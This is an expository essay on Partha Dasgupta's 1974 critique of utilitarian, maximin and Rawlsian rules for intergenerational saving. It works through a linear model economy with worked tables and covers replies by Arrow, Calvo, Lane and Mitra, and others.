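# Dasgupta's 1974 critique of maximin and utilitarian rules for saving between generations

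## The saving problem and the utilitarian answer

The saving problem is how much of its wealth each generation should leave to later ones. A generation inherits farmland, machines, buildings and knowledge, uses up some of them and hands on the rest. What it saves grows, so giving up one unit of consumption today provides more than one unit later. A generation that saved nothing would leave its successors destitute, while one that saved almost everything would live in poverty to make much richer descendants richer still. Later generations can neither repay earlier ones nor object to their choices in time.

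In 1974 the economist Partha Dasgupta took up this question in "On some alternative criteria for justice between generations", published in the *Journal of Public Economics*. He compared principles of justice by the saving each would imply in a small model economy. The established answer at the time was utilitarian. Utilitarians hold that the right policy is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had worked out how much a nation should save on this view.

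The philosopher John Rawls wanted to replace utilitarianism altogether. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book whose first edition came out in 1971, described the aim as a "reasonably systematic alternative to utilitarianism". For people living at the same time he favoured maximin, the rule that picks whatever is best for the worst-off. Across time that rule would lead to no saving at all, as Simmons (1975), in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, points out, so Rawls proposed a separate savings principle for generations. But he did not go far into calculating the saving rates it would require. Dasgupta (1974), in *On some problems arising from Professor Rawls' conception of distributive justice*, a companion to the journal article, tried to state the principle precisely and proved that it conflicts with Pareto efficiency. (A path is Pareto inefficient if some other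 feasible path makes at least one generation better off and none worse off.)

### Ramsey's theory

Ramsey imagined a community that lasts forever, with a constant population and a constant capacity for enjoyment. He assumed that enjoyments at different dates can be added together, that no war or earthquake destroys people's savings, and that no later generation selfishly consumes them. He refused to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to "weakness of the imagination".

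If a community has no end date, total enjoyment may be infinite on many saving paths, which then cannot be ranked by their totals. To avoid this problem, Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he named Bliss, and looked for the path with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss over all time. His rule was that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of one more pound of spending, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment.

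John Maynard Keynes gave Frank Ramsey a short argument for his saving rule. Suppose a family saves £300 a year. If it saves one pound less, it delays its approach to Bliss by 1/300 of a year. It therefore loses 1/300 of the gap between Bliss and its present enjoyment, but gains the enjoyment of spending one more pound now. At the best rate of saving, the loss and the gain are equal.

Ramsey's example was a family with £500 a year. On his illustrative scale, spending £200 gives 3 units of utility and Bliss is 8, so the gap is 5. An extra pound is worth about a sixtieth of a unit to someone who spends £200, and 300 times a sixtieth is 5, so the family should save about £300. Ramsey admitted that this was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest", but he did not take it as a reason to give up the theory.

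### The linear economy

The model that Wolf (2012), in *Intergenerational Distributive Justice*, takes from Dasgupta's 1974 work is simpler than Ramsey's, and it will serve for every principle discussed below. Call it the linear economy. Generation *t* inherits wealth K(t) and consumes C(t) of it. The rest grows before the next generation inherits it:

K(t+1) = α(K(t) − C(t)), where C(t) is at least zero and at most K(t).

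The return, α, is the factor by which saved wealth grows from one generation to the next. The saving share, *s*, is the fraction of inherited wealth that a generation does not consume. A path is a list of what each generation consumes, and it is feasible if it satisfies the equation with the given starting wealth K(0).

The model has no uncertainty and a single good, which people can either consume or invest. There are infinitely many generations, all the same size, and their choices don't affect the size of the population. The return on investment stays the same however rich the economy gets, which is a strong assumption.

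Suppose α = 6, which amounts to a little over 5% a year over the 35 years that Dasgupta has used as the gap between generations. A generation that inherits 100 units must leave one sixth, or 16.7 units, if its successor is to inherit 100 as well. It can consume the other 83.3, and so can every generation after it. If generations persistently consume a larger share, wealth and consumption both shrink towards zero. Wolf reports that Dasgupta wanted to exclude such schemes at the outset because it would "not be very just" for early generations to leave nothing to later ones. Every saving share from one sixth up to nearly one would still be allowed.

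### The utilitarian path

To choose among these, a utilitarian needs two more numbers. The first is the curvature, η, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^η, so at η = 2 it drops to a quarter. A higher η means more aversion to inequality. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, compares two people who live on $360 and $36,000 a year. At η = 2, halving the rich person's consumption is about as bad as cutting the poor person's by 1%.

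The second number is β, the weight on the next generation's well-being relative to this one's. If β is 1, all generations count equally. If it is below 1, the planner applies pure time discounting, giving well-being less weight only because it comes later. This differs from counting an extra dollar for less because its recipient will be rich, which curvature already accounts for.

The best path follows from shifting a single unit. Suppose generation *t* consumes one unit less. The loss is the value of its last unit of consumption, C(t)^(−η). The next generation inherits α more units, and if it consumes them all, everyone after it is exactly where they would have been. The gain is α times the value of that generation's last unit, weighted by β. On the best path the loss equals the gain, since otherwise moving a little wealth one way or the other would raise the total:

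C(t)^(−η) = αβ · C(t+1)^(−η), and so C(t+1)/C(t) = (αβ)^(1/η).

Consumption therefore grows by the same factor in every generation. With a constant saving share wealth grows by the factor αs, and consumption, being a fixed fraction of wealth, grows in step with it. Setting the two growth factors equal gives the answer:

s = (αβ)^(1/η) / α.

With α = 6 and no discounting, *s* is about 0.41 when η = 2 and about 0.85 when η = 1.1. The table shows the first three generations for both of these cases, starting from a wealth of 100. It also includes two cases with discounting and the path that keeps wealth constant.

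| Case (α = 6) | Saving share of wealth | Share of income saved | First generation consumes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, η = 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 59 | 145 | 355 |
| β = 1, η = 1.1 | 0.85 | 82% | 15 | 77 | 391 |
| β = 0.5, η = 2 | 0.29 | 15% | 71 | 123 | 213 |
| β = 0.1, η = 2 | 0.13 | −5% | 87 | 67 | 52 |
| Wealth kept level | 0.17 | 0% | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The second and third columns differ because *s* is a share of wealth, whereas newspapers report saving rates as shares of income. A generation that leaves one sixth of its wealth has added nothing to what it received, so its saving rate out of income is zero. In general, the saving rate out of income is (αs − 1)/(α − 1). The two measures can differ widely over short periods. For example, at a return of 4% a year, someone who leaves 96% of their wealth untouched each year saves roughly nothing out of income.

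The formula for *s* includes neither the date nor the level of wealth, so a later generation that repeats the utilitarian calculation gets the same saving share and keeps to the plan. A plan is time-inconsistent if a later generation applying the same principle would abandon it. Ramsey saw in 1928 that a constant discount rate matters for avoiding this. If people discounted the next fifty years more steeply than the years after, he argued, they would compare 2000 and 2050 at a different rate from people alive in 2000.

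Sometimes the undiscounted sum has no best path. At η = 1 and β = 1 the formula gives *s* = 1, so every generation saves everything and nobody consumes anything, which is the worst path available. The same problem arises when α = 1 and wealth does not grow. Dasgupta's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), credits this case to David Gale and describes it as a cake to be shared among infinitely many people. Equal slices would be ideal, but dividing the cake equally would leave each person with nothing. A best path does exist when η is above 1 and the return is positive, because well-being then has a ceiling and growing consumption approaches it fast enough for the total shortfall to stay finite. On the level path the total shortfall grows without limit, so the undiscounted utilitarian always prefers growth to constant consumption.

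### The dilemma

At η = 1.1 without discounting, the first generation lives on 15 units, whereas on the level path it and every later generation would have 83. The second generation gets 77, and from the third on, people are far richer than anyone on the level path. The poorest generations therefore give up consumption to benefit richer ones. The utilitarian sum favours this because each unit the first generation gives up becomes six for the second, and at this curvature that gain outweighs the difference in living standards until the second generation consumes about five times as much as the first.

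Dasgupta's best-known example of this uses Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, which set η = 1 and discounted well-being at only 0.1% a year. Dasgupta put those values into the linear economy with a return of 4% a year and found that people should save 97% of their income. With η at 2, 3 and 4, the figure falls to about 49%, 32% and 24%.

Discounting also reduces saving. At β = 0.5, which corresponds to a discount rate of 2% a year over 35 years, the first generation in the table consumes 71 units instead of 59. But discounting gives later generations less weight, and enough of it leaves them with very little. When αβ is below 1, the growth factor is also below 1 and consumption shrinks towards zero. At β = 0.1 and η = 2, the eleventh generation consumes less than 7 units, in an economy that could have given every generation 83.

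That result requires heavy discounting at α = 6, though, with β below one sixth, or a discount rate above 5% a year. If high-return linear economies were the only concern, moderate discounting would avoid both problems.

The problem is harder when the economy depends on an exhaustible resource, such as oil. In 1974 Dasgupta and the economist Geoffrey Heal studied a simple model where production needs both capital and such a resource. They showed that any positive discounting of well-being makes the best consumption path decline to zero in the long run. Robert Solow showed in the same year that with no discounting, consumption rises without limit. The linear economy helps to explain the difference. As the resource dwindles and capital accumulates, the return on further investment falls, so α falls towards 1. Any fixed β below 1 will eventually make αβ less than 1, and from then on consumption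 falls. If β is exactly 1, this never happens. The discounted result is uncomfortable because the planner lets consumption decline to zero even where capital substitutes well enough for the resource to sustain a constant, decent level of consumption for ever.

### Judging a principle by its results

The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew a lesson about method from problems of this kind, which Dasgupta explains and endorses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The lesson is that no ethical principle should be treated as sacrosanct, because nobody can know in advance what it will conflict with. Before arguing over policy, one should apply rival assumptions to economies that are not implausible and consult one's intuitions about how well each generation does. On this view, it is a mistake to settle whether β equals 1 by reflecting on impartiality alone, as Ramsey did.

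Koopmans also had a more abstract reason for doubting that equal weights are an unproblematic default. Suppose we want to assign a number to every endless stream of well-being, so that nearly identical streams get nearly identical numbers, and making one generation better off and none worse off always raises the number. Koopmans, and later Peter Diamond, showed that no such measure can treat all generations equally. This result gives only limited support to ordinary discounting because, as Dasgupta notes, the conditions are compatible with a discount rate as close to zero as one likes.

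How much the test can show depends on the model economy. Stern complained that the 97% figure came from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agreed but replied that in large computer models nobody can see which assumption produces the result. That is a good defence of simple models in general, but a weaker defence of this one, because its assumption of a constant return matters a great deal. With no discounting and η = 1, the linear economy has no solution, but Cai and Nitta find one in *Treating the Future Equally* by assuming diminishing returns. In their economy, the best saving ratio equals the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If that is a third of a percent, people should save a third of output, and the economy settles down to a steady state. Some of the sacrifice that seems to follow from impartiality therefore comes from assuming that returns to investment never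 diminish.

A more basic objection to Koopmans's method is that intuitions about outcomes may be less trustworthy than the principle they are supposed to test. People who recoil from saving 82% of income may be reacting to an unfamiliar number, since they have spent their lives in economies where nobody saves that much and no investment reliably multiplies sixfold per generation for ever. They also belong to the generation that would have to do the saving. Ramsey's remark about weak imagination can be read as explaining this bias. If people picture the distant future dimly, their sense of what is too much to ask will be biased in their own favour, and correcting the principle to fit it would build the bias in. Kenneth Arrow, by contrast, held that the intuition against very high saving is strong enough to count against treating all generations alike.

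The linear economy cannot settle the dispute, because an unacceptable saving share counts against a combination of β, η and α, not against equal weights alone. Dasgupta responded in 2008 by keeping β close to 1, since he found the philosophers' case against discounting hard to rebut, and raising η to between 2 and 4. Whether this is legitimate depends on what η means. For Ramsey it described how enjoyment actually varies with consumption, and one cannot adjust a fact about enjoyment because the resulting saving rate is unwelcome. If η instead expresses how much a society ought to mind inequality, choosing it partly by its results is reasonable, but the theory then departs somewhat from the plain sum of enjoyment that Ramsey started with. As η rises without limit, the saving share falls toward 1/α, which gives the level path. Maximin leads to the same path when each generation cares only about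 its own consumption.

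## Maximin saving and the path that alternates between poor and rich generations

Maximin leads to constant consumption because later generations cannot repay the first for what it saves. In the linear economy with α = 6 and a starting wealth of 48, if each generation consumes five sixths of what it inherits, everyone inherits 48 and consumes 40. If the first generation consumes only 39, its successors inherit 54 and can consume 45 each, but the first generation is then the worst off, with 39. If it consumes 41 instead, its successors inherit 42 and can consume only 35 each. The minimum falls below 40 in both cases, so under maximin the first generation should pass on exactly what it inherited.

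This holds however poor the society is, so an economy that starts in poverty is, in Simmons's words, "doomed to poverty". A society that starts with a wealth of 6 can consume 5 units per generation forever. If its first generation consumed 4, every later generation could consume 10, but maximin forbids this because the first generation would consume 4 instead of 5.

Diminishing returns make little difference to this result. Ha-Huy (2019), in *A tale of two Rawlsian criteria*, proves that maximin keeps capital constant in any economy that starts below the golden rule, the stock that supports the highest constant consumption. Population growth matters more. If each generation were twice as large as the last, keeping wealth per head constant at α = 6 would mean leaving a third of wealth instead of a sixth. Technical progress reduces saving, because if later generations are going to be richer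 anyway, the first can raise the minimum by running down its capital.

There are arguments for the constant path. Simmons notes that when everyone has the same tastes, it is the only efficient path on which no generation envies another. Ha-Huy also reaches it by assuming a planner who doesn't know which discount factor is right and judges each path by its lowest discounted average over all factors between 0 and 1. Growth does badly on this test because a factor near 0 puts almost all the weight on the first generation, which has to consume less so that later generations can have more. But the result depends on including such low factors. Earlier work that Ha-Huy cites shows that if the planner rules out very steep discounting, a poor enough economy grows.

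Rawls rejected plain maximin between generations. He suggested instead that people choosing principles should think of themselves as representing family lines, with some concern for their descendants. Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, calls it "completely unfair to Rawls" to attribute maximin to him in this setting.

### Adding concern for children

In 1973 Arrow worked out what maximin implies if parents care about their children. Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, attribute the same analysis to Dasgupta's two 1974 papers as well. In its simplest version, the welfare of generation *t* is

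W(t) = v(C(t)) + b·v(C(t+1)),

where v is the value of consumption and b, the heir weight, is how much a generation cares about its children's consumption relative to its own. Maximin now applies to W, not to consumption alone.

Let v(C) = −1/C, which has a curvature of 2, and let b = 2/3. The values are negative, and closer to zero is better. Start again from a wealth of 48 and the level path of 40. If the first generation gives up one unit, its children get six. Since it values a unit for them at two thirds of a unit for itself, it gains about four times what it loses. It should therefore keep shifting consumption to its children until the two generations stand in the same ratio as on the utilitarian path, with b in place of β:

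C(1) = √(αb) · C(0) = 2C(0).

The amount the first two generations can consume depends on how much they leave to the third. If they leave it 48, it faces the same choice as the first generation did, and C(0) + C(1)/6 must equal 48 − 48/36, or about 46.7. With C(1) twice C(0), the first generation consumes 35 and the second 70, and then the pattern repeats.

| Generation | Inherits | Consumes | Leaves unconsumed | Constant consumption that would give it the same welfare |
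|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, third, fifth … | 48 | 35 | 13 | 43.75 |
| Second, fourth, sixth … | 78 | 70 | 8 | 50 |
| Every generation on the level path | 48 | 40 | 8 | 40 |

The last column converts welfare back into consumption. The first generation's welfare is −1/35 − (2/3)/70, or about −0.038, which is what it would have if it and its children both consumed 43.75. On the level path, its welfare would be about −0.042. Every generation, including the worst-off, does better on the alternating path, so constant consumption is Pareto inefficient once people care about their children.

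No other path gives the worst-off generation more welfare. To raise the first generation's welfare above this level, the first two generations would have to use up more than 46.7 between them, leaving the third with less than 48. The third would then need at least as much welfare from a smaller inheritance, and the shortfall would multiply by 36 every two generations until the wealth ran out.

Economists call this pattern a sawtooth. Arrow's theorem, as Suga and Udagawa state it, also covers concern for more than one later generation. If each generation cares about the next two, the cycle lasts three generations, with consumption rising through each cycle and then dropping back. The pattern occurs only if αb is above 1, which means that a unit saved for one's children is worth more than a unit consumed. At α = 6, any weight b on one's heirs above one sixth is enough. With a smaller weight,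 the level path remains the best.

The sawtooth is a strange result for a principle of justice. A generation gets 35 or 70 depending on whether it is an odd or even number of generations from the start of the plan. A poor society still stays poor, since its wealth returns to 48 every second generation. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* quotes Arrow, who thought it "at least questionable" that the pattern matched "any intuitive idea of justice".

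Suga and Udagawa offer a partial defence. They start from the standard egalitarian axiom that if two paths differ only in the welfare of two generations, the path that favours the worse-off generation is better. Here a transfer of consumption also affects the parents of those who gain or lose, so they restate the axiom for runs of successive generations. Combined with a weak Pareto condition and the requirement that a best path exists, the restated axiom selects only the sawtooth path. The pattern is therefore egalitarian about welfare, where welfare includes parents' satisfaction at how well their children live. Anyone who thinks justice concerns what people themselves have to live on can still object that the generation that gets 35 lives on half of what its children get.

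### Why the second generation would abandon the plan

The second generation inherits 78, and the plan has it consume 70. If it applies maximin afresh to itself and everyone after it, it faces the first generation's problem with 78 units instead of 48, so the solution scales up in proportion. The original plan is time-inconsistent because the new solution has the second generation consume about 57 instead of 70, and its children about 114.

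Everyone from the second generation on does better under the new plan. Measured by equivalent constant consumption, the second generation goes from 50 to 71 and the third from 43.75 to 81. Only the first generation loses, having saved expecting its children to consume 70. The inconsistency comes from dropping people from the comparison once they are dead. If the second generation still counted its parents' welfare when looking for the minimum, it would have no reason to change the plan.

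If every generation replans like this, the sawtooth never happens. Each generation consumes 73% of its inheritance, and consumption goes 35, 57, 92, 150 and so on. The poor society escapes poverty, but no generation intended this path, and the first generation ends up with the equivalent of 41.4, less than the 43.75 it planned for. A first generation that foresaw this would allow for its children's reaction when deciding how much to save, which is the idea behind Nash equilibrium saving.

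Guillermo Calvo, in 1978, objected to the way Arrow and Dasgupta had modelled family feeling. In their version parents care about what their children consume, but not about the fact that their children care about the grandchildren. As HET Website explains, Calvo let each generation care about its children's welfare as a whole, which includes concern for the next generation, and so on down the line. Welfare then becomes an endless discounted sum:

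W(t) = v(C(t)) + b·v(C(t+1)) + b²·v(C(t+2)) + …

Calvo showed that this rule can still lead to time inconsistency but need not, and that a standard growth model has a consistent solution.

In the linear economy, the change removes both the poverty and the inconsistency. With the same numbers as before, consumption doubles each generation under the plan that is best for the first generation, from 32 to 64 to 128. Every later generation is better off than the first, so raising the minimum means doing the best for the first generation. The second generation inherits 96, applies the rule afresh and consumes 64, as planned.

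A discounting utilitarian with β equal to 2/3 would choose this same path. Maximin no longer affects the result, and the heir weight plays the same role as pure time discounting. If αb is below 1, maximin matters again and the best path is the level one. So Calvo's version gives consistent plans in this economy, but it loses what was distinctive about maximin when people care enough about their descendants to want growth.

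It is less clear how far the result extends beyond simple models. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, studied maximin with a nonlinear technology and generations whose preferences conflict. He found that the best plan is sometimes time-consistent and sometimes not. He also extended the consistent case to a wide class of models, partly overturning an earlier result. Time inconsistency is therefore a problem for some versions of maximin with family feeling, but not all.

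### Mixing maximin with a discounted sum

Another response is to keep some of maximin and some of utilitarianism. Three decades after Dasgupta's article, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in a longer paper with the same title as Long's, developed a "mixed Bentham-Rawls" rule, named partly after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It ranks paths by

(1 − θ) × (the discounted sum of well-being) + θ × (the well-being of the worst-off generation),

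where θ is between 0 and 1. Well-being here depends only on a generation's own consumption.

The rule modifies one that Graciela Chichilnisky proposed in 1996, which adds to the discounted sum a term for how well people do in the infinitely distant future. In many growth models her rule has no best path, because society can always do better by further delaying the switch to the policy that favours the distant future. Replacing that term with the well-being of the worst-off generation avoids this problem in the models that Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long study.

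The table shows what the mixed rule implies in the linear economy with α = 6, β = 0.5, η = 2 and a starting wealth of 100.

| Weight on the worst-off (θ) | First generation consumes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discounted utilitarianism) | 71 | 123 | 213 |
| 0.25 | 74 | 111 | 192 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 95 | 165 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 82 | 125 |
| 1 (maximin) | 83 | 83 | 83 |

For any θ below 1 the economy eventually grows, so a poor society can escape poverty, but its first generation gives up less than it would under the discounted sum alone. The rule also protects later generations from heavy discounting. Even at β = 0.1, giving the worst-off generation a weight of about 8% is enough to stop the decline towards zero and keep every generation at 83 for ever.

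Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long find a similar compromise when returns diminish. They simulate an economy that starts with half the capital it would eventually have under discounted utilitarianism. Maximin holds consumption at 89% of the eventual utilitarian level for ever. The discounted utilitarian starts at 71% and saves almost 30% of output. With θ at 0.5, consumption stays at about 83% for five generations while capital builds up, and then rises towards the utilitarian level. The first three generations have on average 22% more well-being than under discounted utilitarianism. (The model discounts well-being by 5% and writes off 10% of capital per unit of time, which are more like annual figures, so its "generations" may be closer to years.)

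Figuieres, Long and Tidball (2016), in *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls' Just Savings Principle*, prove more generally that the gap between the richest and poorest generations is smaller under the mixed rule than under discounted utilitarianism. They argue that this brings the mixed rule closer to what Rawls wanted, a period of accumulation followed by one in which no further net saving is necessary. They acknowledge that discounted utilitarianism can also produce those two phases, so the case for the mixed rule must depend on its lower inequality.

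The mixed rule is still time-inconsistent. In the row for θ = 0.5, the second generation inherits 134 and was supposed to consume 95. If it applies the rule afresh, it is the worst-off generation left to consider, so it gets the extra weight and consumes 104. When only the first generation is at the minimum, setting θ to 0.5 has the same effect as halving the weight of every later generation, on top of the usual discounting. Ramsey warned about this kind of uneven discounting in 1928.

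The choice of θ is also hard to justify. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long argue that a family line may discount its future consumption as an individual would, but that it also consists of many people and owes something special to the least fortunate of them. This is a reason to include both terms, but it doesn't determine how much weight each should get, and in the table the third generation's figure ranges from 83 to 213 depending on that weight. The argument for discounting is also doubtful, because a person who discounts their own future has less later, whereas a generation that discounts its descendants leaves other people with less. The rule is meant to capture Rawls's view, but he rejected pure time discounting between generations and would have set β to 1.

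## Rawls's savings principle as an equilibrium between generations

Rawls bases his own proposal for saving on an agreement made in the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be. They don't know which generation they belong to, so they cannot tell whether their society is poor or rich, agricultural or industrial, but they know they all belong to the same one. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the group agrees on can change that. If its members care only about themselves, they have no reason to save anything. Rawls therefore had them represent family lines and care about their descendants.

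They then ask how much they would be willing to save at each stage of development if every other generation followed the same criterion. Rawls suggests that they imagine themselves as fathers and compare what they should set aside for their sons and grandsons with what they would feel entitled to claim from their own fathers and grandfathers. When the two estimates agree, they have found the fair rate for that stage. The resulting schedule of rates, the just savings principle, requires low saving from poor societies, higher saving from richer ones, and no net saving once just institutions are secure. Rawls expected the test only to rule out extremes, such as very high saving in a poor society or none at all.

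### Dasgupta's equilibrium

Saving by "the same criterion" can mean more than one thing. Simmons takes Rawls to mean that each person picks one rate on the assumption that all other generations will save at that rate too. The rate then depends on which generation chooses. In the linear economy with α = 6 and η = 2, where parents care about their children's consumption as much as their own, the first generation would like everyone to save 27% of their wealth. The second, which benefits from its parents' saving, would like everyone to save 55%.

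Dasgupta looked instead for a Nash equilibrium, a list of saving shares in which no generation would prefer to change its own share given the others'. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had already treated saving as a game between generations in 1968. In their model, according to the Nobel Prize committee's 2006 background paper on Phelps, people care equally about their children's and grandchildren's consumption but more about their own. Their children feel the same way one generation later, so parents want their children to save more than the children will choose to. Phelps and Pollak showed that equilibrium saving can be too low for everyone. A government that forced all generations to save more could then benefit them all, because each can gain more from its descendants' extra saving than it loses by saving more itself.

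Dasgupta used the simpler kind of family feeling behind the sawtooth path, with heir weight b on the children's consumption. Suppose a generation consumes one unit less. Its children inherit α more units, but they save a share s′ of whatever they inherit, so they consume only α(1 − s′) of the extra. In equilibrium, the parents' loss equals the value they place on their children's gain:

C(t)^(−η) = bα(1 − s′) · C(t+1)^(−η).

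If every generation saves the same share, then s′ = s and consumption grows by the factor αs. Substituting this into the equation gives

(αs)^η = bα(1 − s).

With η = 2, α = 6 and b = 1, this becomes 36s² = 6(1 − s), so s = 1/3. Consumption doubles each generation, and people save 20% of their income. The utilitarian equation is the same except that it has β in place of b(1 − s), which equals 2/3 here, so a utilitarian with β = 2/3 would choose the same path. This match is awkward for Rawls, who rejected pure time discounting.

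Other lists of shares also make each generation's choice best given the next one's. Dasgupta set them aside because they either exhaust the stock or lead to wasteful saving. Suppose the first generation in the example saves 34% instead of a third. That is its best choice only if its children save 37%, because when children pass on more of their bequest, their parents have to leave them more to provide the same consumption. Saving 37% is best for the children only if the grandchildren save 52%, and the next two generations have to save 86% and 99.6%. If the economy starts with a wealth of 3, the fifth generation inherits about 223 and consumes less than 1. If the first generation instead saves 32%, the second has to save 25%, and the third would have to consume about one and a half times what it inherits. The stock runs out, so the list cannot continue.

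The constant share avoids both problems. Dasgupta credited the Rawlsian rule with "a number of attractive properties". Simmons points out that one of these is time consistency, because each generation already does what it prefers, given what the others do. The rule also lets a poor society grow, which plain maximin does not. But Simmons adds that earlier generations in a growing economy will envy later ones.

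### Why the equilibrium is inefficient

If the first generation starts with a wealth of 3, in equilibrium it consumes 2 and leaves 1, which grows to 6. The second consumes 4 and leaves 2, which grows to 12, and the third consumes 8.

If the first generation now consumes 1.9, it leaves 1.1, which grows to 6.6. The second generation can then consume 4.6 and still leave 2, so the third inherits 12 as before. The table gives each generation's welfare, again using v(C) = −1/C.

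| Generation | Consumes in equilibrium | Welfare | Consumes after the change | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −0.750 | 1.9 | −0.744 |
| Second | 4 | −0.375 | 4.6 | −0.342 |
| Third | 8 | −0.188 | 8 | −0.188 |

The first two generations gain and nobody later loses, so the equilibrium is Pareto inefficient.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose the first generation gives up a very small amount and the second consumes everything that amount grows into. For each unit given up, the first generation loses C(0)^(−η) and gains bα · C(1)^(−η). In equilibrium the loss equals bα(1 − s) · C(1)^(−η), so the first generation's net gain is bαs · C(1)^(−η), which is positive whenever people save anything. The second generation gains too, because it consumes more and leaves its children the same inheritance.

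The cause is that parents expect their children to pass on part of any extra bequest. One unit of saving gives the children six extra units, of which they consume four and save two for the grandchildren. The parents care nothing for the grandchildren's consumption, so those two units have no value to them, and they save less than they would if the children consumed all six. Here parents want their children to save less, which is the reverse of the disagreement in Phelps and Pollak's model. Forcing every generation in this economy to save a larger share would therefore make the first generation worse off, because its children would have to save more of what it left them.

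The two generations could not easily arrange the improvement themselves. A second generation that inherited 6.6 would prefer to consume 4.4 and leave 2.2, though this would raise its welfare only from −0.342 to −0.341. The first generation's extra sacrifice would then leave it with welfare of −0.754, which is lower than in equilibrium. Telling the second generation to spend the additional 0.6 on itself wouldn't help either, because it could do so and save more of the rest.

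### Lane and Mitra's reply

John Lane and Tapan Mitra answered the criticism in 1981, in *On Nash Equilibrium Programs of Capital Accumulation under Altruistic Preferences*. The first generation in the example may have had parents who cared about its consumption and expected it to be 2. If the parents consumed 1 and the first generation consumes 1.9 instead of 2, the parents' welfare, by the same measure, falls from −1.5 to about −1.526. This loss is roughly four times as large as the first generation's gain. Lane and Mitra showed that a class of equilibria is efficient once this obligation to the previous generation is counted.

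The constant-share path belongs to that class. We can show this by adding up the welfare of all generations, including the earlier one, and giving each generation two thirds of its parents' weight. Every generation's consumption then appears in the total twice, once in its own welfare and once in its parents'. The combined weight on consumption also falls by a third each generation, so the total is highest on the path that a utilitarian with β = 2/3 would choose, which is 2, 4, 8. A change that benefited one generation and harmed none would raise the total above its maximum, so no such change exists. Without the earlier generation, the first generation's consumption appears only once and carries too little weight to justify 2 units.

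In *Economic Growth With Intergenerational Altruism*, Bernheim and Ray (1987) reached a similar conclusion for a more general growth model. Under certain natural conditions, equilibrium paths are efficient and "modified Pareto optimal", but never Pareto optimal in the traditional sense.

The reply fails if there is a true first generation. Nobody before it expected it to consume 2, so nobody loses when it consumes 1.9, and Dasgupta's criticism stands. Whether such a generation exists depends on where the obligation comes from. If it comes from parents' concern for their children, there has hardly ever been a first generation, since people cared about their children long before anyone proposed a theory of justice. If it comes from a just agreement about saving, the first generation to live under that agreement has no such obligation to its parents. Rawls needs the obligation to come from the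 agreement, because the savings principle is meant to settle what generations owe each other, and so an expectation counts as an entitlement only if the principle already supports it.

The harm to the first generation's parents is also odd. The first generation gives up 0.1 because it would rather its children had 0.6 more, and its parents count as worse off because their child did what it preferred. They would not count as worse off for this reason if they cared about the child's welfare as a whole, as in Calvo's version of family feeling. With b at 2/3, that version also leads to the path 2, 4, 8. The path is then Pareto efficient even with a true first generation, because any change to it would make that generation worse off.

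The same consumption figures can be efficient or inefficient depending on what parents care about. No other path would give every generation more to consume, and the inefficiency Dasgupta found is a mismatch between consumption and parents' wishes. *Nonpaternalistic intergenerational altruism* describes a more serious failure in other models, where some equilibria provide less consumption at every date than is feasible. These equilibria can arise only if people care directly about the welfare of descendants beyond their children.

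### Saving without family feeling

Simmons noticed another weakness of the equilibrium rule in 1975. If b is zero, nobody saves anything. Even with a positive b, wealth can shrink from one generation to the next, as it does in the linear economy with α = 6 whenever b is below one fifth. At b = 0.1, consumption in that economy falls by about 27% each generation, and Dasgupta wanted to exclude such schemes as unjust. The requirements of justice would then depend on how much parents happen to care about their children. Simmons doubted that economists had established altruism firmly enough to build it into models of equity.

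He proposed that each generation should instead leave the next the same productive possibilities it inherited. This gives people a reason to save even if they care only about themselves. In an economy with several kinds of capital, they could still use up one kind while building up another. With a single kind of wealth, as in the linear economy, his rule gives the level path, so a poor society stays poor.

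Philosophers objected to the family assumption for a different reason. English (1977), in *Justice between generations*, argued that Rawls's solution was "built into the premises of the theory". The theory was supposed to show that people ought to save for their successors, but Rawls assumed that they already wanted to. He later came to regard the assumption as defective and dropped it. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, describes the replacement. The people in the original position again care only about their own interests, but they must choose a principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed. Since they do not know which generation they belong to, they have to follow it too. Rawls credited the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and acknowledged that English had reached it independently.

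The revision avoids Dasgupta's inefficiency result. If people care only about their own consumption, nothing the second generation does with an extra 0.6 can compensate the first for giving up 0.1, so the path 2, 4, 8 is Pareto efficient. But it is no longer an equilibrium, because every generation would prefer to save nothing. People have to save because the principle requires it, so the theory needs an explanation of why they would comply.

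It also becomes harder to say how much they should save. Suppose everyone in the linear economy must save the same share, and each generation wants the share that maximises its own consumption. The first generation wants zero, the second a half, the third two thirds and the tenth nine tenths. People who don't know which generation they belong to know only that the share they would want lies between nothing and almost everything. Rawls's demand that the rate be bearable at every stage rules out the highest rates but still allows a wide range of lower rates.

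### Just institutions or continued growth

Rawls thought the purpose of saving is to build and maintain just institutions, so he would not have accepted endless growth as the aim. He also thought it a mistake to believe that a just society "must wait upon a high material standard of life". Dasgupta's model has no level at which saving has achieved its purpose. In its equilibrium, consumption doubles each generation for ever and is about a thousand times higher after ten generations.

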